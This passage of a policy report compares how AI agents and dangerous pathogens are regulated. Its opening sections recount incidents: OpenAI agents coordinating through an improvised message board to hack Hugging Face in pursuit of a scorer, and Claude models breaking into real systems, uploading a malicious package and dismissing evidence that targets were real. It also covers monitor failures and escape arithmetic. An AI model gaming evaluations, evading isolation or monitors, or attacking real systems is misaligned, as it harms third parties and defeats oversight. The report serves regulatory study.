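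On these figures, the scaffold made far more difference than the weights. But the tests and models were different, and Anthropic doubts how well its simulation predicts real-world behaviour. A production scaffold also protects people only while somebody uses it, and a thief who copied the weights would leave it behind.

The setting can change behaviour even when the weights and scaffold stay the same. As a mild example, Claude's vending business did well in Anthropic's offices but lost money at the Wall Street Journal. Gardhouse and colleagues add that users could easily manipulate its decisions, so its losses depended partly on who was buying.

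### Many agents at once

Two studies from November 2026 suggest that agents can behave worse in groups, and that the way people organise agents affects how safe they are. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan et al.) compared teams of agents with single agents on software and consulting tasks. Agents in teams did less checking, and they ignored or deflected problems more often. Group chats and mutual criticism did not reliably help, but naming one agent as safety lead did. *Worse Together* (Paliskara et al.) simulated four situations in which people share a resource, and found worse results when each person had their own agent than when one agent served everybody.

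Numbers matter more when agents can share what they learn. Suppose that each of 1,200 agents has one chance in a thousand of finding a way onto the internet. If they can't communicate, about one of them will get out on average. If they can, the chance that at least one finds a way is

1 − (1 − 0.001)^1200 ≈ 70%,

and every other agent can then follow. The expected number of agents with internet access rises from 1.2 to about 840. The probability is invented, but it shows how a rule based on the ability of one agent could badly underestimate a group.

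### The break-in at Hugging Face

Something like this happened at OpenAI in July 2026, when the company was running tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark of hacking exercises. OpenAI meant to isolate the agents from one another and from the internet, but METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 of them had communicated through an improvised message board. They sent more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week, and about 700 agents joined an attack on Hugging Face.

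The agents were trying to get a passing score. They had already worked out the answers, but they expected the scorer to also check how they had obtained them, and they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI had not built that check into its version, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

The weights contributed persistent behavioural tendencies. OpenAI attributes most of the activity to an internal research model that it never planned to release, although GPT-5.6 Sol agents also took part. Looking back at a training run that contributed to this model, the company found that attempts to probe the surrounding computers and to communicate without permission had become more common as training went on. Training had rewarded some of the cheating. Even so, some agents that found the message board recognised the attack as wrong and refused to join.

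OpenAI had run the agents without the production scaffold. It had also reduced their refusals and switched off its usual classifiers to measure their maximum hacking ability (OpenAI, 2026). The agents used a very large amount of reasoning. OpenAI already had monitors that read a model's reasoning, but did not run them on these tests. The company estimates that its current monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

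The setting gave the agents a motive and an opportunity. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 ExploitGym tasks, and some of those 198 were impossible. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. All the agents could reach the same internal software service, which was meant for installing packages. They could also use it to leave messages and, through a flaw, to reach the internet.

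METR concludes that the group then achieved things its members could not have achieved alone, partly because some agents risked failing their own task to run experiments that would inform the rest. While it was active, a single agent sent about a tenth of all the assignments on the board. One agent hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems, then went ahead when another posted a message telling it to, so testing that agent by itself might have found only the hesitation.

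Several duties could have helped beforehand. A duty to reassess the weights during training might have revealed the growing habit of probing. In late May, an OpenAI team saw an agent using a message board and getting onto the internet, and a duty to report warning signs could have put that observation to use. A duty to monitor internal agents would have had the clearest effect. A setting trigger based on the number of agents and the systems they shared would have required somebody to check the isolation before the tests began. Compute thresholds could bring such a model within a law's scope, but they would not distinguish this test from a harmless one, and the EU's exclusion for internal testing might have removed the model from scope anyway.

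### Anthropic's four incidents

After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched its own records, and in September 2026 it published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models had broken into real systems during hacking exercises. The same outside partner had built all four tests. According to each prompt, Claude had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. Each run involved a single agent, so group effects did not contribute to the break-ins.

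The setting was clearly at fault, and Anthropic believes proper isolation would have prevented all four incidents. At first it thought poor isolation explained most of what had happened. But after publishing *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), it found that the models had tended to explain away evidence that their surroundings were real, and had pursued their tasks recklessly.

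Its researchers tested this by rerunning the models from points within the original records, with some of the evidence changed. In the most serious incident, Mythos 5 had uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository, and 15 outside systems had installed it. When the researchers added stronger hints that those systems were real, Mythos 5 behaved much as before, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Claude Opus 4.7 had attacked a company because the company shared a name with the fictional target, even though the model had identified the company as real. When the researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, it went ahead much less often. The same kind of change in the setting therefore had a large effect on one set of weights and little on another.

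An internal research model stopped its attack once it realised its target was real, but in most reruns it carried on. In the fourth case, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into other organisations' systems after it had been unable to abort its task, which suggests that the scaffold contributed. A working way to abort might have prevented that incident.

As in OpenAI's tests, the models ran without their usual safeguards against hacking. Anthropic found that the classifiers it ships with Claude Fable 5 would have blocked all three incidents it studied in depth. The classifiers in its coding product's automatic mode would have blocked two of them.

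The most obvious duty is to verify that the test environment is isolated before running a model without safeguards. It would have to apply to both the model's developer and the company that builds the test, and Anthropic now sets requirements for such partners. Isolation would not cover every case. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a separate test in which AISI deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access, and the model still took unauthorised actions. A test like that needs live monitoring and a written limit on which systems the agent may touch. None of the prompts in Anthropic's four incidents contained such a limit.

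OpenAI and Anthropic had both removed safeguards to measure what their models could do, and a duty to test weights thoroughly would require developers to do the same. A law that requires dangerous-capability tests therefore also creates some of the most dangerous deployments, so it should set conditions for how developers and their partners run those tests.

### Why no factor has a fixed share

The ARC-AGI-3 results show why no single percentage of the danger can be attributed to the weights. GPT-6 Astra scored 81.1 points higher at maximum effort in the adapter than at low effort in the standard scaffold. Effort's share of that gain depends on whether effort or the scaffold changes first, and neither order is more correct. Raising effort first adds 45.2 points, or 56% of the gain. If the scaffold changes first, raising effort adds only 0.6 points, or less than 1%.

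In that example, a better scaffold can replace extra reasoning. In AISI's hacking tests, newer weights and larger budgets reinforce each other instead. Accidents such as the ones at OpenAI and Anthropic are more like a chain, in which several things all have to go wrong. A simple model of the expected number of accidents is

N × p × q × (1 − m),

where N is the number of runs, p is the chance that an agent tries to leave its test, q is the chance that the containment fails if it tries, and m is the chance that a monitor or a person then stops it in time. With 10,000 runs, p = 1%, q = 5% and no monitoring, the expected number is five. A scaffold that cut p a hundredfold would reduce it to 0.05, and so would a monitor that caught 99% of escapes. Perfect isolation would reduce it to zero.

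An investigator could therefore truthfully say that the failed isolation caused all of Anthropic's accidents, and also that well-behaved weights would have prevented all of them, so the blame cannot be split into shares that add up to 100%. It is more useful for a legislator to ask which cause somebody can fix most cheaply and reliably. In a company's own test environment, that is probably weak isolation or monitoring. Nobody can guarantee isolation or monitoring for published weights, so more depends on what the developer did before release.

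The formula treats the terms as independent, which is too optimistic. Agents that share discoveries make q grow with N. The weights can also weaken the monitoring. New monitors that Anthropic tried out, which read a model's reasoning after the event, missed the Mythos 5 incident because the reasoning led them to treat the environment as simulated. *The Conscience Fallacy* (Singhal, 2026) describes a related problem that engineers call common-mode failure, in which every copy of a model shares the same defects. If a company uses the same model as agent and monitor, the monitor may accept the same faulty justification as the agent, and adding more copies of the monitor would not help much.

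## How biosecurity regulates by list: the select agents

Long before AI lawmakers did, biosecurity regulators had to decide what a safety duty should attach to. The strictest US biosecurity rules attach to named organisms and toxins, which the law calls select agents. ("Agent" here means something that causes disease, not software.) The list includes Ebola virus, the poison ricin and the bacteria that cause anthrax. With a few exemptions, anyone who keeps one must follow the rules, whatever they mean to do with it.

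### From purpose to possession

US law first regulated pathogens by the holder's purpose. The Biological Weapons Anti-Terrorism Act of 1989 made it a crime to hold a pathogen for use as a weapon. But the National Research Council's *Sequence-Based Classification of Select Agents* (2010) explains that prosecutors had to prove the holder did not have peaceful intentions.

In 1995 an Ohio man, Larry Wayne Harris, used a false letterhead to order plague bacteria by mail from a culture collection. Owning the bacteria was not illegal, so prosecutors charged Harris with fraud. In the same year the Aum Shinrikyo cult, which had also tried to make biological weapons, released nerve gas on the Tokyo subway. Congress passed an antiterrorism law in 1996 that required the health department to list dangerous agents and control their transfer. The first list had 46 entries, according to *Trimming tiers*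 (2025), a Georgetown University paper on how agents are added to and removed from the list. A laboratory that already had a listed organism and never shipped it did not have to register.

That gap became hard to defend after someone mailed anthrax spores to journalists and senators in the autumn of 2001. The USA PATRIOT Act, passed that October, barred certain people, including those with serious criminal convictions, from possessing select agents. A 2002 law extended the rules to possession and use, and created a parallel list for threats to animals and plants. The Federal Select Agent Program has run in this form since 2003. Over 14 years, the basis for regulation had changed from hostile purpose to shipment, and then to possession alone.

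### What puts an organism on the list

The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) runs the programme for threats to people, and the agriculture department's Animal and Plant Health Inspection Service (APHIS) runs it for threats to animals and crops. Some diseases, such as anthrax, fall under both.

For the human list, the 2002 law requires the health secretary to consider how an agent affects health, how contagious it is, and whether treatments and vaccines exist. The secretary may add any other criteria that seem appropriate. CDC's *Possession, Use, and Transfer of Select Agents and Toxins* (2024), the rule that last revised the list, breaks these down into 15 considerations, including the death rate and the burden on hospitals. The law also requires a review of the list at least every two years.

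By 2008 the list had grown to 79 entries, and a 2010 executive order required the agencies to rank them by risk and consider removing some. The agencies cut the list to 66 and created Tier 1, initially 13 agents with the greatest risk of deliberate misuse and the most potential for mass casualties or severe economic harm. A laboratory that holds a Tier 1 agent must assess whether each person is suitable before granting access. It must also have extra physical barriers and intrusion alarms, and train its staff every year to recognise a colleague who may be a threat.

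### What a registered laboratory must do

An application for registration lists the select agents a laboratory wants to hold, the people who will have access, the rooms, and the work. Inspectors visit before the Federal Select Agent Program issues a certificate. The certificate allows only the work it describes, so laboratories often have to request amendments. The programme approved 960 amendments in 2024, according to its latest annual report, and 677 of them added or modified a work objective. Holding a listed organism therefore triggers duties that also regulate the setting and the use.

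The FBI checks each person's records and repeats the check every three years. At the end of 2024, 8,902 people had approval. The programme turned away 18 during the year, seven because they were in the country unlawfully and six because of criminal convictions.

Each laboratory must also have a security plan against theft, a safety plan against infection, and a plan for responding to incidents. Inspectors can arrive unannounced. They made 196 inspections in 2024. Registration normally lasts three years. Nobody may send a select agent to another laboratory without prior approval, and the recipient must be registered. Violations can bring fines and up to ten years in prison.

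Hospitals need different rules because they can't choose which germs their patients bring in. An unregistered laboratory that identifies a select agent in a patient's sample must report it and then either destroy it, send it to a registered laboratory, or register to keep it.

The programme also restricts three types of experiment, which need separate approval even in a registered laboratory: giving a select agent resistance to a drug that doctors, vets or farmers rely on to control it, making DNA that encodes the most lethal listed toxins, and creating hybrids of the viruses behind SARS and COVID-19. Broader oversight of risky experiments has developed mostly outside the programme, through research policies that began in 1976.

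### The record so far

Anderson-Samways and Acharya (2023) studied the programme in *Catching bugs*, written for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank. The table shows their figures alongside those in the latest annual report.

| | Earlier figure | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Registered organisations | About 300 in 2016 | 230 at the end of the year |
| Registrations suspended or revoked | About 10 in total by 2016 | None |
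| Restricted experiments | About 10 prevented by late 2021 | Two requests, both approved |

The ten suspensions built up over more than a decade, during which other laboratories joined and left, so ten out of 300 does not mean a failure rate of about 3%. Anderson-Samways and Acharya infer from the suspensions that laboratories would have taken more risks without the programme. That is reasonable, since inspectors found serious violations and stopped them, but nobody knows how many of those violations would have led to an infection or a theft. Their other main evidence is interviews with three former CDC officials, who had worked with the programme and may be inclined to think well of it.

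The programme reports that since 2003, work with select agents in regulated laboratories has killed no laboratory workers and made nobody in the general public ill. This is a good record, but there is no similar group of unregulated laboratories to compare it with. *Trimming tiers* points out that the government has no mechanism for measuring whether the rules reduce risk.

The list has least effect at unregistered laboratories, as the accident figures show. In 2024 the programme received 273 reports of a "release", which includes any event that might have exposed a worker, and 190 of them came from unregistered laboratories. Of the 945 people who received medical checks or treatment afterwards, 876 (93%) worked at unregistered laboratories. None of them became ill. A typical case might be a hospital technician who handles a sample on an open bench and learns only later what was in it. Registration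 can't prevent that, because the technician is exposed before anybody knows that a listed organism is present.

Regulators can also miss old stocks. Learn Laws' *Centers for Disease Control and Prevention Proposes Enhanced Reporting* (2026), a training company's summary of a federal notice, says that since 2003 officials have learned of at least 100 discoveries of select agents in places not registered to hold them. Some belonged to scientists who had left, and others had labels with obsolete names. CDC has proposed a special form for reporting such discoveries.

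### What lists do well

The main advantage of a list is that people can usually tell whether it applies to them. A laboratory manager, inspector, shipping company or judge can look up the organism's name without having to estimate how dangerous a project is.

Inspection is also easier because, within each tier, inspectors mostly use standard checklists rather than assessing every project's risk from scratch. Anderson-Samways and Acharya say checklists require less expertise and help even experts avoid missing a step. Laboratories may prepare for the checklist and neglect everything else, although the evidence on this is ambiguous.

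A third strength is that the rules apply as soon as a laboratory obtains an organism. A pathogen can infect a worker or be stolen during basic research, before there is a product, so the rules, unlike the EU AI Act, have no general exemption for research. They also apply however the work is funded. The Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* (2025) notes that the United States has no overarching law on laboratory safety with enforceable penalties, and calls the select agent programme a partial exception. Other federal policies generally don't cover privately funded research.

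The National Research Council, which advises the US government on science, describes the programme's core function as a chain of custody. Each organism keeps its name and legal status as it passes from one registered laboratory to another, so investigators can work out who had it. The council explains that this works less well for pathogens than for nuclear material, because plutonium does not occur in nature in a usable form, and inspectors can weigh it and detect its radiation from a distance. Pathogens live in soil, animals and patients, and because they reproduce, a full count of vials doesn't prove that nothing has left the building.

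### The anthrax letters

The anthrax letters of 2001 killed five people and made 17 others ill. The FBI concluded that the spores came from a flask at the US Army's infectious disease laboratory at Fort Detrick in Maryland, and that Bruce Ivins, the scientist responsible for the flask, had sent the letters. Ivins died in 2008 before prosecutors could bring charges. In 2011 a scientific panel found that the genetic evidence alone was not enough to determine where the spores had come from.

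If the FBI was right, the attacker had a legitimate reason to handle the organism and worked in a laboratory that any sensible licensing system would have authorised. Barring outsiders would not have helped. The present records check probably would not have helped either, because it looks for things like convictions and would pass an employee with none. The suitability assessments and staff training for Tier 1 address this threat more directly, but they depend on colleagues noticing a change in somebody and reporting it, which is hard to inspect.

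The list would have helped more with the investigation. Officials tried to trace every sample of the strain held in American laboratories, and the National Research Council says poor records from before the current rules made this "a difficult and imprecise process at best". Good records also deter insiders somewhat, because a scientist who knows investigators can trace a sample has more reason to fear being caught.

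### Organisms that nobody has listed

A list of names is weakest when somebody makes or finds an organism that has no name yet. When a new disease appears or a laboratory creates a new organism, the agencies consider listing it only after researchers have studied how dangerous it is.

The agencies can list engineered organisms, but only once somebody has recognised the danger. The virus that causes COVID-19 is not a select agent, but the list includes hybrids that combine it with the genes that made the original SARS virus so harmful. It also includes the 1918 influenza virus, which scientists have reconstructed.

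Anderson-Samways and Acharya consider this a major failing, because the worst biological catastrophes might come from pathogens deliberately made more dangerous. They concede that such risks are hard to regulate in any other way, since even experts disagree about how dangerous hypothetical organisms would be. Several proposals to base the US programme more on risk have failed.

Canada combines the two approaches. It requires a licence for potentially dangerous research on pathogens, including newly engineered ones, and applicants must assess the risks of their work and plan how to control them. It also applies stricter rules to a list of known dangerous pathogens. Anderson-Samways and Acharya prefer this system, though they don't show that it has prevented more accidents.

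### Could regulators read danger from a genome?

Synthetic DNA raised a more basic problem for the list. Companies make DNA to order from sequences that customers send them, so a person might in principle obtain a pathogen without receiving a sample from a laboratory. In 2006 a federal advisory board warned that DNA synthesis was weakening control over access to pathogens, and that genetic modification was blurring the boundaries between named organisms. It suggested asking whether regulators could replace the list with a system that predicted danger from the genetic sequence.

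In a 2010 report, the National Research Council concluded that they could not. The function of a single protein is probably the easiest thing to predict from a sequence. It is harder to predict how a group of proteins will work together, and harder still to predict how a whole organism will behave in a controlled environment. It is hardest to predict whether an organism will cause disease, because that depends on how it interacts with a host that is fighting back, often after surviving outdoors or inside an insect. The council thought reliable prediction might be decades away, and possibly more than a century.

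Two further difficulties would remain even with much better biology. First, danger comes in degrees, and one species can include both harmful and harmless strains, but a law with prison sentences needs a definite yes or no. Second, "select agent" is a policy label. Besides an organism's biology, officials consider intelligence reports, economic damage, public fear and the supply of vaccines, none of which appears in a genome. For example, a new vaccine can make an organism less of a threat even though its genome hasn't changed.

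The council also advised against a special research programme to improve such predictions. Anyone who could reliably predict from a sequence that an organism would be dangerous could use the same knowledge to design a dangerous organism.

It found a more modest task to be feasible, which was to classify a sequence as belonging to a known select agent or not. Experts would first draw up a list of the essential parts of each agent's genome. They would then decide how similar a new sequence had to be to each part. In symbols, a genome g would count as select agent A if

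for every part p on A's list, g contains a sequence s with d(s, p) ≤ t,

where d measures the difference between two sequences and t is the largest difference allowed. A computer could apply this test without knowing whether the organism would actually work. Raising t would catch more modified versions of the agent, but also more harmless relatives, such as vaccine strains. The experts would therefore face the same trade-off between misses and false alarms as a legislator who sets a compute threshold. The council estimated that the 82 select agents of the time would need 82 lists of parts and several thousand profiles to match them against, with a small permanent staff to maintain them.

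The council did not recommend building this system, because it had not studied the costs. It recommended more narrowly that the government define the range of sequences covered by each name on the list, so that a DNA company could tell whether an order was legal, and that it weigh a classification system against its cost and complexity. The council also supported ranking the list by risk, which the executive order of July 2010 required as the report was being finished.

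For sequences outside that range, the council described a "yellow flag" system, again as a proposal to consider. A central database would mark genes that evidence had linked to disease. A flag would not make an order illegal, but it might lead the company to call the customer and ask what the DNA was for. Companies could also report flagged orders to a central body, which could notice a suspicious pattern across several suppliers. Because a flag would carry no penalty, officials could add or remove one quickly as the evidence changed.

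The council accepted that a determined person could work around a precise legal boundary. It replied that the rules were only meant to make dangerous organisms harder to get, and that a wholly new synthetic pathogen was not plausible, because nobody could design what they could not predict. The first point still holds, but the second is now weaker, at least for single proteins. Designing a protein was near the limit of the science in 2010 and is now the main purpose of AI models such as ESM3. Designing a complete pathogen is far harder, but some of the listed toxins are single proteins.

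### Screening by name or by function

Some researchers now want DNA screening to check what a sequence does as well as where it comes from. In *Function-based classification of hazardous biological sequences*, Gemler, Mukherjee and colleagues (2022) argue that safety practices built around known organisms may miss new designs with engineered functions. Such a design could be harmful without closely resembling anything on a list.

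Screening by name also produces false alarms. Much of a pathogen's genome performs routine functions that harmless organisms also need, so a match to a listed organism may be weak evidence of danger. *Annotation of Functions of Sequences of Concern*, a 2024 paper, proposes listing sequences with a published role in causing disease, whichever organism they come from. According to the paper, this change would probably leave most sequences from listed microbes unregulated.

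*Synthetic DNA and biosecurity* argued in 2020 that screeners should add what is known about function step by step, without waiting for a complete theory of disease. This addresses the objection that scientists still can't predict function well enough. It also fits the council's own view that uncertain predictions belong in a warning system and not in criminal law. If a company calls a customer because of a mistaken flag, the only harm is an unnecessary phone call.

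But a database of harmful functions would still be a list, though a better one, and would miss functions that nobody has described. It would also gather information that might help somebody with bad intentions, though the council thought this a minor concern so long as the information was already public. Federal policy on screening is unsettled. In 2024 the government set requirements for where federally funded researchers could buy synthetic DNA, and in May 2025 President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace them.

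### Getting off the list

*Trimming tiers* argues that it is much easier to add an organism to the list than to remove one. The agencies have published general criteria for adding an agent but no clear ones for removing it. The paper contrasts this with the US endangered species list, where officials use the same criteria to add and remove species, so everyone knows what counts as recovery.

Three species of *Brucella*, bacteria that infect livestock and sometimes people, show how slow removal from the list can be. CDC asked for comments on removing them in March 2020. Of the 335 replies, 325 supported removing at least one species and two supported keeping them. The agencies published the final decision in December 2024, almost five years later, although the law requires a review every two years. The Federal Select Agent Program's *Changes to the Select Agent and Toxin List* (2024) records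 that all three came off in January 2025, along with two other agents.

The delay affected many laboratories. In 2024 laboratories registered the three *Brucella* species with CDC more often than any other select agents, and these species accounted for 240 of the 1,391 reports CDC received of select agents in samples. The programme was therefore putting some of its effort into organisms that its own agencies had already proposed to remove from the list.

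Listing an agent unnecessarily may also make people less safe. APHIS (2024) expected the removals to "greatly advance research on vaccines and diagnostics". *Trimming tiers* describes a loop in which the rules discourage research on an agent, so good treatments aren't developed, and the agent stays on the list because it lacks them. The argument is plausible, but Anderson-Samways and Acharya found only limited and mixed evidence that the rules have held back work on biological defence.

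The agencies are even more reluctant to relax Tier 1. They have changed its membership twice since 2012, adding a relative of the anthrax bacterium in 2017 and Nipah virus in the latest review. In that review, CDC also proposed removing from the tier the bacteria that produce botulinum toxin, but dropped the idea after public comment.

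## How biosecurity regulates by experiment

Besides the select agent list, the United States has rules that depend on what an experiment does or could produce. Almost all of them are conditions on federal research funding.

### From techniques to effects

The oldest of these rules are the guidelines that the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main federal funder of medical research, introduced in 1976. They apply to research that uses certain techniques, namely recombining DNA from different sources or, in later versions, working with synthetic DNA. An institution that takes NIH money for such work must set up its own biosafety committee to review it. The Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Gain-of-Function Research with Pathogens* (2025) explains that the guidelines then cover all such work at the institution, including projects that NIH doesn't fund.

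The organism then affects how strict the precautions must be. The guidelines sort organisms into four risk groups, from those that don't make healthy adults ill to those likely to cause severe or fatal disease that usually has no treatment. Work on an unmodified pathogen doesn't trigger the guidelines, however deadly the pathogen is, but many institutions ask their committees to review that work too.

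In August 2026 NIH proposed to close this gap by replacing the existing guidelines with a policy that would cover all biohazards and cut paperwork for low-risk research (*Request for Comment*, 2026). According to NIH's summary of the changes (2026), the policy would apply to natural organisms that cause human disease, most genetically modified organisms, and toxins, if the work might endanger human health. The comment period ended on 19 October, and the existing guidelines stay in force until NIH finishes the new policy.

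The 1976 guidelines were mainly about accidents. In 2004 a National Research Council committee, chaired by the geneticist Gerald Fink, addressed deliberate misuse. The Fink report named seven "experiments of concern" and defined them by their effects, such as making a vaccine useless or a disease more contagious. It proposed adding them to the existing review system for recombinant DNA.

The government did not adopt effects as a trigger until March 2012, after a dispute over NIH-funded research on how H5N1 bird flu might spread through the air between mammals. The disease was then thought to kill about 60% of the people who caught it. The 2012 policy dealt with "dual use research of concern", meaning research that somebody could readily misuse to cause serious harm. It covered seven kinds of effect, but only in work with 15 listed pathogens and toxins. In symbols, a project needed extra review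 if

organism ∈ L and effect ∈ E,

where L is the list of 15 and E is the list of seven. Requiring both conditions reduces false alarms, because routine work on a listed pathogen escapes, but it also misses anything absent from either list. The coronaviruses that cause SARS and MERS were not among the 15.

In October 2014 the White House paused funding for some "gain-of-function" research, experiments that give an organism a new or stronger ability. The pause covered experiments expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous. NIH's infectious disease institute sent 18 letters to 14 institutions about affected projects. Newsday's *White House halts funding for flu virus experiments* reports that the government also asked scientists without federal money to stop voluntarily.

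Critics say the pause should have covered an NIH-funded project at the Wuhan Institute of Virology in which researchers modified a bat coronavirus. Defenders reply that the work had not made the virus more transmissible, because both the original and the modified virus could infect human cells. NIH reportedly decided that neither the pause nor the framework that replaced it applied. A rule against making a pathogen worse needs a clear baseline, and critics and defenders were using different ones.

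### Four referrals

The 2017 framework replaced the pause with case-by-case review. If a funding agency "reasonably anticipated" that a project would create, transfer or use an enhanced potential pandemic pathogen, it had to refer the project to a panel in the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS). The panel made a non-binding recommendation. HHS was the only department that set up such a process.

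HHS's preparedness office, ASPR, lists only four projects that reached the panel. *Research Reviews* describes two that arrived in 2018, which the panel accepted with changes. *Research Reviewed Under the HHS P3CO Framework* adds one from 2019, whose enhanced-pathogen portions NIH did not fund, and one from 2024 that received no funding. Every project either changed or lost at least part of its funding, so the record doesn't support the claim in *The Trump Administration Misses Key Deadlines for Imposing Restrictions on Gain-of-Function Research* (Britschgi, 2025) that the panel let almost everything proceed unmodified.

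The weak point was referral. The agency that wanted to fund a project also decided whether to send it to the panel, and no one had defined "reasonably anticipated". In January 2023 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, asked HHS to write a standard for that phrase, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Improved Oversight of Pathogen Research*. Supporters of the framework could say that few projects reached the panel because very few scientists do this kind of work. But outsiders can't calculate how many dangerous projects the framework missed, because HHS never published the cases that agencies considered and didn't refer.

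In May 2024 the Biden administration merged the 2012 and 2017 approaches into one policy with two categories. The lower category extended the old list of 15 to every select agent. The higher category covered experiments that produced a pathogen with enhanced pandemic potential, whatever organism they started with. According to the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health, supporters writing in the New York Times called the policy the clearest set of rules in the world for this research but objected that it covered only federally funded work. It was due to take effect on 6 May 2025, but the day before, President Trump signed an executive order that led to its replacement.

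### The suspensions of 2025

The order required agencies to suspend federally funded research that met a broad definition of dangerous gain-of-function research until a new policy was ready. NIH gave its grantees until 30 June to identify any such projects of their own, according to its *News & Announcements*. In July, NIH suspended more than 40 awards.

At least 22 of them were for tuberculosis research, according to Treatment Action Group (2025), which campaigns for tuberculosis and HIV research. Officials had flagged 12 of the 22 under a clause about making an organism resistant to treatment. Most of the suspended studies used common methods to learn how the bacterium already survives drugs or the immune system, and some were trying to weaken the bacterium. The microbiologists' society ASM (2025) wrote on behalf of 40 organisations that the suspensions had stopped experiments that tuberculosis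 laboratories had done safely for more than 40 years.

Treatment Action Group has an obvious interest in these grants, but some critics of gain-of-function research also objected to the list, complaining that it contained bacterial and fungal projects of little risk to the public and hardly any work on viruses. Richard Ebright, a molecular biologist at Rutgers University who has long opposed the research, told Britschgi that NIH's virology staff had not reported dozens of projects on SARS, MERS and bird flu viruses.

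NIH gave a different account in a statement reposted in OncoDaily's *The Full List of Potential dGOF Projects was Ordered for Pause*. The agency said that staff had identified the projects that might qualify, then "inappropriately" shortened the list by judging which ones did. Matthew Memoli, the principal deputy director, ordered them to submit the full list. According to press reports that Treatment Action Group cites, Memoli put back nearly a dozen tuberculosis studies that NIH's own reviewers had considered safe.

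These accounts are hard to reconcile, and nobody outside NIH can check Ebright's claim without seeing the original lists. If Ebright is right, one broad definition produced many false alarms and many misses in the same few weeks. A broader definition would not catch projects that nobody reports.

### The policy of July 2026

The replacement, *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), was due on 2 September 2025 and came out more than ten months late. It is dated 20 July 2026, and the White House released it on 28 July. In NIH's *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), the agency's director, Jay Bhattacharya, called the policy the first explicit ban on dangerous gain-of-function research.

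The policy drops the list of organisms and covers research with any biological agent, including toxins and engineered organisms. It keeps a list of seven outcomes, nearly the same as the 2012 list of effects and similar to the Fink report's list.

| Outcome in the 2026 policy | Closest experiment in the 2004 Fink report |
|---|---|
| Making the agent's effects more harmful | Increasing virulence |
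| Disrupting immunity or a vaccine's effectiveness | Making a vaccine ineffective |
| Making the agent resist treatment or evade detection | Two separate items: drug resistance and evading detection |
| Making it more stable, transmissible or easy to disseminate | Increasing transmissibility; in part, turning an agent into a weapon |
| Changing which hosts or tissues it infects | Changing which hosts it infects |
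| Making people, animals or plants more susceptible to it | None |
| Creating or recreating an eradicated or extinct agent | None |

An outcome on this list counts only if the research could also cause "significant negative societal consequences", such as a surge in hospital admissions that impairs the health system, or heavy trade losses for farmers. The 2025 order contained a similar condition, but it did not protect the tuberculosis grants, so the condition's effect depends heavily on how strictly officials apply it.

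If both conditions are met, the policy sorts research by how likely the outcome is. Federal agencies may not fund research that seeks one of the outcomes, achieves it, or has a "substantial risk" of achieving it. Research that only could produce one is "potential" dangerous gain-of-function research, and an agency may fund it after review. The policy explains that an outcome is potential if experts would expect it with "a non-trivial likelihood", which excludes results that are technically possible but highly unlikely. For research that doesn't aim at an outcome, this amounts to two thresholds on its probability p:

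- p ≥ s: banned
- n ≤ p < s: allowed after review
- p < n: no special review

The policy gives no value for s or n. A virologist who puts the chance at 5% can't tell from the text whether the project is banned, reviewable or unaffected.

### How a project goes through review

Suppose a university scientist wants federal money to study how a virus becomes resistant to a drug. The scientist must first decide whether the project meets either definition, and attest to the answer in writing. If the project might meet one, a university committee helps write an initial analysis of risks and benefits before the scientist submits the application. The committee needs at least five members with relevant expertise and no conflict of interest. A designated university official then certifies the application.

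The funding agency checks the scientist's answer and can disagree with it. If the agency is considering the project for funding, the scientist and the committee write a full assessment and a risk mitigation plan. The plan must change the experiment so that it involves no dangerous gain-of-function research. The assessment and plan go to a single government-wide review body, which should make a recommendation within 90 days. The agency makes the final decision.

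The university committee checks the project at least once a year. If the work unexpectedly starts to look like banned research, the scientist must stop immediately and tell the agency within 24 hours. A laboratory that fails to recognise and report this can lose its grant and up to five years of eligibility for federal life-science money. Grant terms will also make compliance "material" to payment under the False Claims Act, so an institution that lied about complying could face a fraud case.

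The 2017 panel could approve an enhanced pathogen if the benefits justified the risk. The new body has the narrower job of making sure that a project stays outside the ban. But a footnote to the policy says that a project's possible contribution to medicines and vaccines "should be weighed" against its possible harm. Whether research counts as dangerous may therefore depend partly on how useful it is, and the policy doesn't explain how to weigh the two.

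Restrictions can also depend on where research is done and who does it. Agencies cannot fund life-science research in countries of concern, or by listed foreign institutions and individuals, even if the experiment itself is harmless. Before funding research in other foreign countries, they must assess whether local oversight is good enough.

The policy prohibits purely computational research only if one of these foreign entities is involved. A scientist may use software to design a new organism, but the policy applies once a proposal includes plans to make it. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) notes that, under the policy, an interagency group will also monitor developments where AI and biology meet.

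### Whether the system exists yet

Counting from 20 July 2026, agencies had until 18 October (90 days) to set up the review body and until 17 November (120 days) to publish guidance. They seem to have announced neither by early December. The policy is inconsistent about the guidance deadline, because its introduction gives agencies 180 days, or until 16 January 2027. Institutions also have until 16 January to set up their own committees.

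Projects that NIH flagged in 2025 remain paused until both the body and the guidance are in place, according to NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026). If neither exists, some tuberculosis projects may have been waiting since July 2025 for a review that nobody can carry out.

### Researchers classify their own work

Nearly every version of these rules starts with a judgment by somebody who wants the project to go ahead. The funding agency made that judgment in 2017, and the scientist applying for the grant makes it in 2026. This is practical because nobody else knows the experiment as well, and a central office could not read every proposal from scratch.

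Even honest scientists can get this wrong. Someone who has worked safely with a virus for 20 years may sincerely think a risk is trivial when an outsider would not. Scientists also have an incentive to answer "no", because it avoids months of paperwork and a possible ban, and has no consequences for them unless somebody questions it.

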